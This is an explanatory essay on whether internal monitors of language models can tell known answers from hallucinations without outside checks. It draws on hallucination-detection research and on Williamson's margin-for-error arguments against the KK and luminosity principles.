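# Limits on a system that monitors its own knowledge without outside checks

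## Knowledge, self-monitoring and outside checks

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly but give false answers in the same assured tone, so researchers have built monitors, which are procedures that examine a model as it answers and estimate whether it knows the answer or has made it up. How much researchers could learn from a monitor that uses only the model itself is partly an engineering question and partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Philosophers were debating whether we can always tell what we know long before language models existed.

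*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case and a harder one. In the simple case, a model receives the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" and continues with "Portland". It has no information about her, and Portland is just the kind of word that fits. In the harder case, the model receives "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and may continue with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but the model has a great deal of information about Obama, and the text it learned from often mentions him together with Chicago. Now suppose that a monitor must label each answer known or not known, and that it can read everything inside the model but cannot consult any outside source, such as an encyclopedia or a birth certificate. This is an internal monitor, a procedure whose verdict on an answer depends only on the system's own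 inputs, internal states and outputs.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This produces a next token whether or not the model has any relevant information. Pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, does little to correct this. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in this text aren't labeled as true or false. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a pet's birthday this way because there is no pattern to learn.

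The model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, between receiving the incoming words and producing the outgoing probabilities. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares them to neural activity in a brain, and they are similarly hard to read. Researchers do partly understand their role in recalling facts. Cheang and colleagues, following earlier work led by Mor Geva, describe three steps. The model's early layers build up a detailed representation of the subject, here Obama. Its middle layers carry that information to the last position in the prompt, and its upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt calls for, ideally "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues also traced false answers that rest on a strong association, such as "Chicago", and found that the model produces them through much the same steps.

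### Knowledge and hallucination

Knowledge requires truth. Nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, however sure they feel, because it isn't one. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), which gives this example, reports that most epistemologists accept the requirement. Allan Hazlett has argued against it by pointing to everyday speech, in which fans say they "knew" the home team would lose even after it has won. Most of Hazlett's colleagues consider this an exaggeration.

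Knowledge requires more than truth, though. OpenAI calculates that a model guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but a correct answer would still be a lucky guess rather than knowledge. Being made up and being false are therefore different properties, and a monitor that detects one does not necessarily detect the other.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, describes a leading open model that was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and told to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, all of which were wrong. The inconsistent answers show that the model didn't know. Repeating a question would not expose a confident error, such as a model wrongly answering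 "Chicago" every time with high internal confidence.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can know anything. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, mostly from these two groups. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they do not and 34% said that they do. More respondents thought that a model could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Little in what follows depends on who is right. Four of the five definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues adapted to language models require truth, and 84% of the philosophers rejected the fifth, which counts anything in a model's "knowledge bank" as known. Readers who would rather not apply the word to machines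 can take "the model knows" to mean that the model has the right answer stored and gives it for that reason, not by luck.

### Three questions about self-knowledge

People who ask whether a model "knows what it knows" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

*Does the system know that it knows?* Under the KK principle, anyone who knows that p is in a position to know that they know it, even if they have never considered the matter. Philosophers call a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are, so the principle amounts to the claim that knowing is luminous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains why philosophers disagree about it. Some hold that reflection alone can reveal whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, and they naturally accept the principle. Others hold that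 knowledge can rest on a fact such as the reliability of the process that produced the belief, and a knower may have no idea how reliable that process is. Timothy Williamson's more general argument against the principle does not depend on the second view.

Colin Radford's example of Albert shows how self-monitoring might fail. In a history quiz, Albert says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other answers right too, because he once learned these facts and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date. Critics reply that Albert is too unsure to know it. If Radford is right, Albert knows something without believing that he knows it. The equivalent in a model would be a correct answer that the model hedges or withholds.

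Negative introspection is the principle that if one does not know that p, one is in a position to know that one does not. Ordinary mistakes challenge this principle, because people who confidently believe a falsehood do not know it but usually think they do. Some machinery in language models bears on whether they can tell when they do not know something. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that is on by default and leads the model to say that it has too little information to answer. A name that the model recognises, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" feature, which switches the refusal off. An invented name, Michael Batkin, does not activate the feature, so Claude declines to answer. But the feature can also activate for a name that the model recognises but knows nothing else about, and then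 the model makes up an answer.

*Does the system know how uncertain it is?* This question concerns the model's own state. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that this demand is much the easier one to meet. A model whose internal confidence in an answer is 0.6 need only detect that value and put it into words, whether or not it corresponds to anything outside the model. By their standard, a model that always answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, and says that it is sure, has reported its uncertainty faithfully, even though it does not know the answer and is unaware that it does not.

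### What internal monitors read

The simplest monitors use token probabilities. They report high confidence when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and low confidence when it spreads the probability over many. These monitors can overstate uncertainty about the answer, because the model may be splitting its probability between phrasings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

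Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids this problem. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question ten times in their main experiments, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured how widely they were spread across the groups. For instance, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers say the method catches arbitrary errors like this but does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

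A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect answers and mark each one right or wrong, and the classifier learns which activation patterns go with each mark. It can then score new answers.

The last family of methods relies on the model's own report. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, or show it its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". Steyvers and Peters (2025) note in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that measures based on token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence that models state in words.

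All of these methods are still in use. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new detector against baselines that include token entropy, semantic entropy and probing of hidden states.

### What counts as an outside check

An outside check is any source of information, other than the system itself, about whether the system's answers are true. Examples include reference works, search results, measurements, eyewitnesses, and labels from outside the system that mark answers as true or false.

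A probe trained on labels has already used an outside check. After training it reads only activations, but it relies on a pattern that somebody picked out by checking other answers against the world. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a trained detector relies on future questions preserving that pattern, which they often do not. The version of the "is this true?" method that they tested also used some supervision, though less visibly, through a few worked examples in the prompt. Their own method needs no labelled answers. It uses a second program to sort answers by meaning, but that program checks only whether two sentences have the same meaning, not whether either is true.

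*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests whether a model can label its own answers as right or wrong. It uses a system that records a model's past attempts and their outcomes, then consults the record to estimate confidence in a new answer. When the model's own majority answer was treated as correct, the system recorded the model's confident failures as successes. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with a record of true outcomes. Labels from a separate model, which judged the attempts without seeing the answer key, worked far better. They agreed with the true grading on 91% of the attempts, and the method performed almost as well as it did with true outcomes.

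So an outside check need not be perfect, and labels do contain mistakes. For example, Cheang and colleagues use a sentence saying that Obama studied in Chicago as an example of a true answer, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. A probe trained on such a label would learn the error.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most monitors return a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and a score can be good in two largely independent ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, three quarters of the answers scored 0.75 should be correct. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and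 1 is perfect.

Yona and colleagues show the difference between calibration and discrimination with a deliberately useless score. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, a monitor that assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC is 0.5), so a user relying on it can only accept all 100 or reject all 100. A monitor that gave 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly but be badly calibrated, because answers scored 0.51 would always be right and answers scored 0.50 would always be wrong.

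Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, matters more than calibration for catching hallucinations. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and whose confidence discriminates only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

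A model can accurately report its internal confidence and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it may correctly report an internal confidence of 0.6 when only 30% of such answers are right. Someone has to check the answers to discover the mismatch, and *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that no evaluator can reliably measure calibration without true labels.

### What "in principle" means

A limit on internal monitors is a limit in principle if neither more computing power nor a better reader of the same states would remove it. Many current failures are not of this kind. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into ordinary sentences, sometimes produce false details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. This error comes from the reader, so a better reader might avoid it.

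The same reply applies to disappointing results from probes. As Yona and colleagues describe it, models may encode what is true while researchers lack the tools to extract it. They answer that this assumes a representation of truth that works for the entire long tail of rare facts, and they doubt one exists. Experiments could support either side of this disagreement about what the models' internal states contain.

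Verification also depends on what the observer can see. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes limits on what a model can compute from limits on what a supervisor can verify, and it proves a limit of the second kind. Even if a model could be honest, a supervisor with bounded resources who sees only its text cannot confirm that it is. Someone who can also read the activations has more evidence, so a proof about text alone does not settle what a monitor with full access could do.

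The overlap that Cheang and colleagues found does not show a limit in principle either. Asking where Obama taught and asking where he was born put the model into different states, so a better method of reading those states might still tell the true "Chicago" from the false one. To show such a limit, one would have to hold everything inside the model fixed and vary only the city where Obama was born.

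## The margin-for-error argument against knowing that one knows

Jaakko Hintikka, who built one of the first formal logics of knowledge, accepted the KK principle in 1962, but for an unusually demanding kind of knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning, this kind requires conclusive evidence, evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing. Suppose someone's evidence for p left open the possibility that they did not know p. Further inquiry might then show that they did not know it, which would give them a reason to stop believing p, since people should not believe what they do not know. Their evidence would then not be conclusive, so conclusive evidence for p must also rule out the possibility that one does not know p.

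Hintikka did not claim that everyday knowledge meets this standard. Externalists, who think knowledge can depend on facts the knower may be unaware of, tend to reject the principle, but their opponents can deny that someone unaware of those facts knows. Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) starts instead from the fact that people cannot detect very small differences.

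### The slowly warming morning

Williamson argued against more than the KK principle. His earlier paper *Cognitive homelessness* describes how philosophers are persistently tempted to believe in a realm where nothing is hidden from us, which Descartes located in one's own mind. Feelings seem to be the best candidates for such a realm. Anyone who feels cold can seemingly tell that they do, which would make feeling cold luminous.

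Suppose that a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Now divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, numbered from 0 at dawn to n at noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four statements that cannot all be true:

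- Luminosity: if she feels cold at moment i, then at moment i she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin: if she knows at moment i that she feels cold, then she feels cold at moment i + 1.
- Beginning: she feels cold at moment 0.
- End: she does not feel cold at moment n.

She feels cold at moment 0, so by the luminosity premise she knows it. By the margin premise she then feels cold at moment 1, so she knows that too, and therefore feels cold at moment 2. Over a six-hour morning, 21.6 million such steps lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, when she feels hot.

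The story stipulates its beginning and end, so either the luminosity premise or the margin premise is false. Williamson keeps the margin premise because he thinks knowledge requires safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states roughly that someone knows a truth only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. At moment i + 1 the woman is almost as confident that she feels cold as she was at moment i, and on almost the same basis. If she has stopped feeling cold by moment i + 1, her confidence then is misplaced. Williamson infers that her confidence a millisecond earlier was not reliable enough for knowledge. He therefore rejects luminosity and concludes that at some moment she feels cold but is not in a position to know that she does.

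At dawn she knows that she is freezing. Luminosity fails only near the boundary, in what Srinivasan calls liminal cases, where a very slight difference would put the case on the other side. Even there she need not be mistaken. If she believes that she feels cold, her belief is true but too close to being false to count as knowledge.

### From feeling cold to knowing

The argument applies to any condition that one can gain or lose in steps too small to notice, not just to feeling cold. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008), the most detailed attack on the argument, gives several examples: an agonising pain that slowly fades, two synonyms that drift apart in meaning, and how a computer looks to someone whose eyesight gradually blurs.

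People also gain and lose knowledge gradually. A woman who reads a sign from close up and then walks slowly backwards, forgetting each glimpse as the next one comes, knows what is on it at the start but not at the end. Replacing "feels cold" with "knows what is on the sign" in the four statements turns the luminosity premise into the KK principle, which states that whenever she knows, she knows that she knows. The margin premise becomes the claim that if she knows that she knows, she will still know one small step later. The same contradiction follows, so at some distance from the sign she knows what is on it without being in a position to know that she knows.

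Williamson has a second argument that applies to knowledge directly. A man tries to judge by eye the height of a distant tree, which is 600 inches tall. His eyesight is too poor to distinguish heights an inch apart, so if he knows that the tree is not n inches tall, it is not n + 1 inches tall either. Suppose he knows this about his eyesight, and knows whatever follows from things he knows. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By the KK principle he knows that he knows this, so he can deduce that the tree is not 1 inch tall. Repeating these steps, he can deduce that it is not 2 inches tall, and after 600 rounds he "knows" that it is not 600 inches tall, which is false. Williamson blames the KK principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one could avoid both arguments by holding that no true belief is knowledge, or that every true belief is, but few people would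 accept either.

### A model with numbers

Suppose a quantity takes whole-number values from 0 to 100, and a condition C holds whenever the value is 50 or more. A system has to judge whether C holds but can determine the value only to within 5. At a value of 70, for example, what it knows is compatible with any value from 65 to 75. The system knows that C holds when C holds at every value compatible with what it knows, so its margin for error is 5.

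| Statement | True from |
|---|---|
| C holds | 50 |
| The system knows C | 55 |
| It knows that it knows C | 60 |
| It knows that it knows that it knows C | 65 |
| Ten layers of "knows" | 100 |
| Eleven layers of "knows" | never |

At 57, the open values run from 52 to 62. C holds at all of them, so the system knows C. But if the value were 52, the open values would run from 47 to 57, and the system would not know C. The same is true at 53 and 54. At 57 the system cannot rule out these three values, so it knows C without being in a position to know that it does. From 50 to 54, C holds but the system does not know C. It also does not know that it does not know C, so negative introspection fails there too.

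A more sensitive system would have a smaller margin, so the KK principle would fail over a narrower range. With a margin of 1, the system would know C at 51 and above, and know that it knew C at 52 and above, so the principle would fail for C only at 51. It would never fail for C only if the margin were zero.

Logicians explain the failure with a relation called accessibility. A case x is accessible from a case w if everything one knows in w is true in x, so that for all one knows in w, one is in x. The relation is reflexive, meaning that every case is accessible from itself, because nobody knows a falsehood. The relation is transitive if, whenever y is accessible from x and z is accessible from y, z is accessible from x. It is not transitive in the model, because 52 is accessible from 57, and 47 from 52, but 47 is not accessible from 57.

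Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gives a short proof that the KK principle holds throughout such a model exactly when accessibility is transitive. Suppose that y is accessible from x and z from y, but z is not accessible from x. Let p be the proposition that one is in a case accessible from x. In x, one knows p. In y, one does not know p, because p is false in z and z is accessible from y. Since y is accessible from x, one does not know in x that one knows p. Conversely, suppose that in x one knows some proposition q without knowing that one knows it. Then there is a case y, accessible from x, in which one does not know q, and so a case z, accessible from y, in which q is false. But q is true in every case accessible from x, so z is not accessible from x and transitivity fails.

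These models assume a perfect reasoner who knows everything that follows from what they know. Real thinkers fall far short of this, but the assumption is harmless here because the failure to know that one knows comes from limited discrimination, which weaker reasoning would not fix.

The table also suggests a solution to the old puzzle of the surprise exam, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A teacher announces a surprise exam for next term. The pupils reason that it cannot be on the last day, because they would expect it the evening before. With the last day ruled out, they can rule out the second-to-last day in the same way, and so on until no day is left. But to rule out the second-to-last day, they have to know that their reasoning about the last day works. To rule out the day before that, they have to know that they know it, and every earlier day adds another layer.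 If each layer requires a stronger position than the one before, the pupils can rule out a few days at the end of term but not the whole term. This fits most people's sense that the reasoning is convincing at first and then goes wrong somewhere.

### Knowing something when one probably does not know it

Someone who knows something without knowing that they know it might fall only slightly short of that further knowledge. To measure how far short they fall, Williamson treats everything the person knows as their evidence and gives every case equal weight at the start. He then calculates the share of cases the evidence doesn't rule out in which a statement is true.

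At 55, the system's knowledge leaves open the 11 values from 50 to 60. C holds at all of them, so the probability of C is 1. The system would know C at only six of them, 55 to 60, so the probability that it knows C is 6/11, or about 0.55. The probability that it knows C is 8/11 at 57 and 1 from 60 upwards.

When one knows a one-sided condition like C, the probability that one knows it is never below a half. For narrower claims, that probability can be much lower. At 55 the system also knows that the value lies between 50 and 60. It would not know this at 54, where it could not rule out 49, or at 56, where it could not rule out 61. It knows the claim at just one of the 11 open values, so the probability that it knows is 1/11, even though the claim itself has probability 1.

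In Williamson's example, someone looks from a distance at a clock with an unmarked dial and a single hand, which can point to any of a very large number of positions. If the viewer can place the hand to within five minutes and it points to four o'clock, the most they know about the time is that it is between 3.55 and 4.05. They would not know this if the hand pointed anywhere else. If the margin covers h positions on each side, the probability that they know it is 1/(2h + 1). With positions one second apart, h is 300 and the probability is 1/601. Putting the positions closer together can make the probability as low as one likes. It is this low or lower at every position on the dial, so the viewer can know that it is low.

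These extreme figures concern the strongest claim the viewer knows. The viewer can also know that the time is between 3.30 and 4.30, and know that they know it, because that claim leaves a wide margin for error on both sides. Someone who makes only cautious claims will seldom be in the position Williamson describes.

The result does not depend on the simplicity of the clock example. Real viewers do not know exactly how good their eyesight is, but Williamson shows that if a viewer's margin is as likely to be wider than its actual value as narrower, the probability that they know the strongest claim is still no more than a half and may be close to zero. It also does not matter much if evidence and knowledge are different things, because the viewer's evidence about the hand would have its own margin.

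In another version, the hand has an apparent position as well as a real one, and the viewer knows the apparent position exactly. The further the appearance is from the truth, the less the viewer knows about the time. When the two match exactly, the probability that the viewer knows the strongest claim is again 1/(2h + 1). The KK principle therefore fails even when the viewer knows exactly how things seem, because how much the viewer knows also depends on how far the appearance is from reality, which the appearance alone does not determine. When the two differ slightly, the viewer's beliefs about the time can all be true without all being knowledge.

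Williamson holds that one can know something even when one's evidence makes it nearly certain that one does not know it. He argues that denying this leads to scepticism. Stricter standards for knowledge amount to a wider margin for error, and every margin above zero produces the same pattern until it covers the whole dial and the viewer learns nothing by looking. He accepts an awkward practical consequence. Suppose that it is rational for Hamlet to act if and only if he knows that p. If Hamlet knows that p, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he does not, it is still rational for him to act, and if he holds back, he has a good excuse but no justification.

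### The charge that the argument is a sorites

A sorites is a paradox that depends on a vague word. One hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, so by removing hairs one at a time we can "prove" that nobody is bald. The example of the warming morning also moves by tiny steps from a clear case to its opposite, and several philosophers suspect that the argument built on it is a sorites too. According to Srinivasan, Wai-hung Wong derives the margin premise from two others. The first, which nobody disputes, is that if the woman knows that she feels cold, she feels cold. The second is plainly a sorites premise: if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next. Wong concludes that we should reject the margin premise and keep luminosity.

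Srinivasan replies that Wong has found one way to support the margin premise, but Williamson supports it with the safety requirement instead. The margin premise is also weaker than a sorites premise, because it starts from "she knows that she feels cold" rather than "she feels cold". Without the luminosity premise, its instances do not form a chain. But Weatherson (2004) observes in *Luminous Margins* that a premise's failure to lead to paradox is not a reason to believe it.

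The story can also be told without vagueness. Srinivasan imagines that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of some sensation, and that the woman has exactly 100. The border is then sharp, but she is no better at detecting it. The numerical model also has a sharp border, since C begins at exactly 50. The objection that the argument depends on vagueness therefore fails against a version based on limited discrimination, provided that safety, or something like it, supports the margin premise.

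### Whether knowledge has to be safe

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh deny that knowledge requires safety. In their example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a man pours himself a glass of water and drinks it. The woman beside him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have spitefully added a toxin with no taste, smell or colour to the water. The man believes he is drinking pure water. He seems to know this, although his belief could easily have been false.

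Bogardus, in *Knowledge Under Threat*, answers that the example confuses two kinds of risk. The man was in danger of error just before he formed his belief, but it does not follow that he formed it unsafely. Berker, who rejects Williamson's argument on other grounds, is not persuaded by such counterexamples either. He says that in each of them, either it is unclear that the person knows or it is unclear that the two cases are similar enough. Bogardus does not end up defending safety, though, and offers a new counterexample that he considers successful.

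The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the margin premise could survive without safety. If the woman no longer feels cold at moment i + 1 and has noticed no change since moment i, many people find it hard to see how she could have known at moment i that she felt cold. Berker warns against relying on this intuition, because a defender of luminosity can report an equally strong intuition on the other side, and intuitions about vague words in nearly identical cases are what make a sorites seductive. Without safety, the margin premise keeps some appeal but loses its main independent support.

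### From safety to the margin premise

In his own, more precise criticism, Berker grants that knowledge requires safety but argues that the margin premise still does not follow. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but it allows the thing believed to be false in similar cases where one does not believe it. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment she stops feeling cold. She never has a false belief, so nothing in the actual morning makes her last true belief unsafe. One could close the gap by adding that if she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she believes it at the next. But this really is a sorites premise, because it implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold.

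Srinivasan repairs the argument without that premise. She begins with belief-safety, the principle that someone knows that a condition holds only if it holds in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe that it does. Similar cases include ones that never happen. So for the woman to know that she feels cold, there must be no close possible case in which she feels just as she does at the next moment and still believes that she feels cold, even if she in fact stops believing it at the right moment.

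She then adds an empirical premise about creatures like us, that we are disposed to believe alike in similar cases. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles would be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, whether or not they actually formed that belief. From these two premises the margin premise follows:

1. Suppose that at moment i the woman knows that she feels cold. Then she believes it.
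2. Because she is disposed to believe alike in similar cases, there is a possible case, sufficiently similar to moment i, in which her sensations are exactly those of moment i + 1 and she believes that she feels cold.
3. Since she has knowledge at moment i, belief-safety requires her belief in that possible case to be true.
4. So she feels cold in that case, and since her sensations there match those of moment i + 1, she feels cold at moment i + 1.

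Berker had objected that repeatedly applying a premise like the one in step 2 leads to an absurd result. Each step takes us to a slightly warmer person who still believes that she feels cold, until we reach someone who feels as though she were at the centre of the sun and still believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan thinks such a person is possible, for example as a victim of prolonged psychological conditioning. Although each case in the series is similar to its neighbours, the last is nothing like the first, so it has no bearing on what people know on an ordinary morning.

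The repair may have its own weakness. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, argues that the version based on outright belief tacitly assumes that sufficient similarity is transitive, which it is not. This assumption may enter at step 2. The woman's disposition at moment i + 1 guarantees a case close to moment i + 1 in which she believes that she feels cold, but the argument needs a case close to moment i. One case might be close to both moments if the steps are small enough, but Vanrie reports that some natural attempts to fix the problem fail.

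### Feelings that guarantee their own detection

Srinivasan's step 2 also assumes that a feeling and the belief about it can occur one without the other. Many defenders of luminosity deny this. They hold that the connection is constitutive, meaning that part of what it is to feel cold, at least for someone who is paying attention, is to believe that one feels cold.

Weatherson illustrates this with a man called Mr Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold. When the feeling stops, so does the belief, so there is no nearby case in which he has the belief without the feeling. Weatherson supports this with an argument about what safety should mean. If Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438, he does not know it, even though what he believes could not have been false, since sums do not change from case to case. The guess is unsafe because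 he could easily have formed a different belief, such as that the answer is 338. Safety therefore depends on whether the belief itself could easily have gone wrong, and Mr Davis's belief that he feels cold could not.

Berker's objection needs less than this. He considers the claim that anyone who has done everything possible to decide whether they feel cold will believe they feel cold only if they do. He does not try to prove this claim, but objects that Williamson has to assume it is false, when defenders of luminosity typically start from something like it. Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive luminosity*, reaches a similar result while allowing that people are sometimes wrong about their feelings. On his account, a true belief that one feels cold is based on the feeling itself, but a false one cannot be, because the feeling is absent. The false belief therefore has a different basis, so it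 does not make the true one unsafe.

These replies may protect the luminosity of feelings, but they do little to defend the KK principle. Believing that one knows something does not guarantee that one knows it. Weatherson accepts this and gives the example of knowing where to buy the best Guinness. That knowledge does not bring with it an infallible belief about itself, so one can have it without knowing that one does. He endorses Williamson's case against the KK principle but rejects the general argument about feelings. Ramachandran similarly concludes in *Anti-luminosity* that the argument about feeling cold fails, but that there is a counterexample to the luminosity of knowing. Berker agrees that the argument works for facts about the outside world, such as whether the temperature outdoors is below a certain level. People detect temperature inexactly, so if their belief changed at precisely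 the right moment, it would be luck.

Berker also points out that the argument concerns knowledge, not justified belief. A justified belief can be false, so it need not be safe, and Williamson's morning example is compatible with anyone who feels cold being justified in believing that they do. Williamson later argued that rational belief faces a similar problem. If what it is rational to believe about the clock hand also depends on a margin, it can be rational to believe something even when it is almost certain, on one's evidence, that believing it is not rational.

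### Degrees of confidence

Williamson wanted an argument against the luminosity of feelings that would work even if people have a feeling exactly when they believe they have it, so he turned from belief to degrees of confidence. Srinivasan states the principle he needs, which she calls confidence-safety. Under this principle, if someone knows with a certain degree of confidence that a condition holds, then it also holds in every sufficiently similar case where their confidence is the same or slightly lower. This applies even when the lower confidence is too weak to amount to belief.

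Suppose that belief requires a confidence of at least 0.80. At moment i the woman's confidence that she feels cold is 0.80, so she believes it, and the belief is true. At moment i + 1 her confidence is 0.79, so she no longer believes it, and she no longer feels cold. She has no false belief at either moment. But at moment i + 1 she is 0.79 confident of something false, so by confidence-safety she did not know at moment i that she felt cold.

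As before, Srinivasan adds the premise that creatures like us are disposed to have similar levels of confidence in very similar cases. So if the woman has a given level of confidence at moment i, there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which she feels exactly as she does at moment i + 1 and her confidence is at most slightly lower. Together with confidence-safety, this again gives the margin premise. The argument does not assume that she could ever falsely believe she feels cold, so it is compatible with a constitutive connection between the feeling and the belief.

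Berker thinks that confidence-safety demands too much. He imagines someone whose feeling of cold, measured in an invented unit called the freezon, falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls exactly in step with the feeling, and she stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold. Confidence-safety implies that she sometimes fails to know that she feels cold, although her beliefs seem to Berker as reliable as they could be. He compares her to a warning light that turns red above a set temperature. We call a good light reliable even though no real one changes colour instantly at the exact threshold.

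Srinivasan answers that confidence that rises and falls in proportion to a quantity is far from ideal. Henry watches a glass fill with water, and his confidence that it is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. He is a poor judge, because he is 20% confident of this when the glass is only a fifth full. Henrietta, who watches a glass drain, is a better judge. Her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. But when it is 49% empty, she is already 79% confident of a falsehood. If confidence measures how far someone is willing to rely on a claim, she would sometimes act on this one while it was still false. Srinivasan takes this to undermine her knowledge a moment later, when the claim has only just become true.

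Srinivasan's most persuasive case involves barns. Mirra sees a row of real barns with a row of fakes behind it. She is 70% confident that the first row consists of barns, just enough for her to believe it, and 69% confident that the second row does. She believes nothing false, but it sounds odd to say that she knows the first row is real. Anyone who shares this reaction has a reason to accept confidence-safety, at least for knowledge of the outside world. A defender of luminosity can still insist that knowing one's own feelings is a special case, which involves no detection and so cannot be more or less reliable. Srinivasan replies that this protects luminosity by changing what "knowledge" means.

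This strict requirement rules out knowledge only near the boundary, so it does not lead to the scepticism that Berker also worries about. Even Henry often knows that a glass is at least half full. It is still disputed whether someone who gets every case right, but with almost equal confidence on either side of the boundary, knows in the last case before it. The answer matters less for the KK principle, because showing that a belief about one's own knowledge can be false does not require confidence-safety.

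Srinivasan concedes that some possible creatures escape the argument. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% straight to 80% the instant the glass became half empty, she would not be almost as confident of a falsehood in any similar case, and the glass's being half empty would be luminous for her. Likewise, feeling cold would be luminous for someone whose confidence dropped sharply when the feeling stopped. The drop need not be from certainty to zero, but it has to come at the boundary in very similar possible cases as well as in the actual one. Berker and Srinivasan agree that physical systems rarely behave like this, and Srinivasan considers it very implausible that humans do. Her argument therefore rests on an empirical claim about how a creature forms its beliefs. Digital devices often switch abruptly at a threshold, and some defences of the KK principle begin with measuring devices.

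## Whether a device that reads its own state escapes the argument

A circuit could store a system's confidence in an answer as a whole number from 0 to 100 and turn on a light whenever the number is 80 or more. If we count the light as the circuit's belief that its number is at least 80, the circuit has this belief exactly when the belief is true. The light has no half-lit state, so at 79 the circuit is not even nearly confident that the number is at least 80, and its margin for error is zero. "The number is at least 80", "the circuit knows this" and "the circuit knows that it knows this" all become true at the same point, so the condition is luminous for the circuit. Srinivasan allows for such cases, because her argument rests on an empirical premise about creatures like us.

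The circuit can do this because it has only 101 states and can tell them all apart, whereas the woman on the slowly warming morning passes through millions of states that she cannot distinguish from their neighbours. Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 by two ranges of voltage, which engineers keep far enough apart that small electrical disturbances do not turn one into the other. A fault could still cause a wrong reading, but there is no reason to expect more faults at 80 than at 20, so there is no zone of ignorance around the threshold.

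In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson proves a more general version of the argument, which helps to show what is special about the circuit. The proof covers the one-handed clock with an unmarked dial, including cases where viewers do not know how good their eyesight is. It assumes that all positions on the dial are alike, that the viewer can rule out at least one of them, and that the viewer would miss some small rotation of the hand, even if the hand's apparent position turned with its real one. If accessibility were transitive, we could repeat the unnoticed rotation until the hand reached the position the viewer had ruled out. Accessibility is therefore not transitive, and the KK principle fails.

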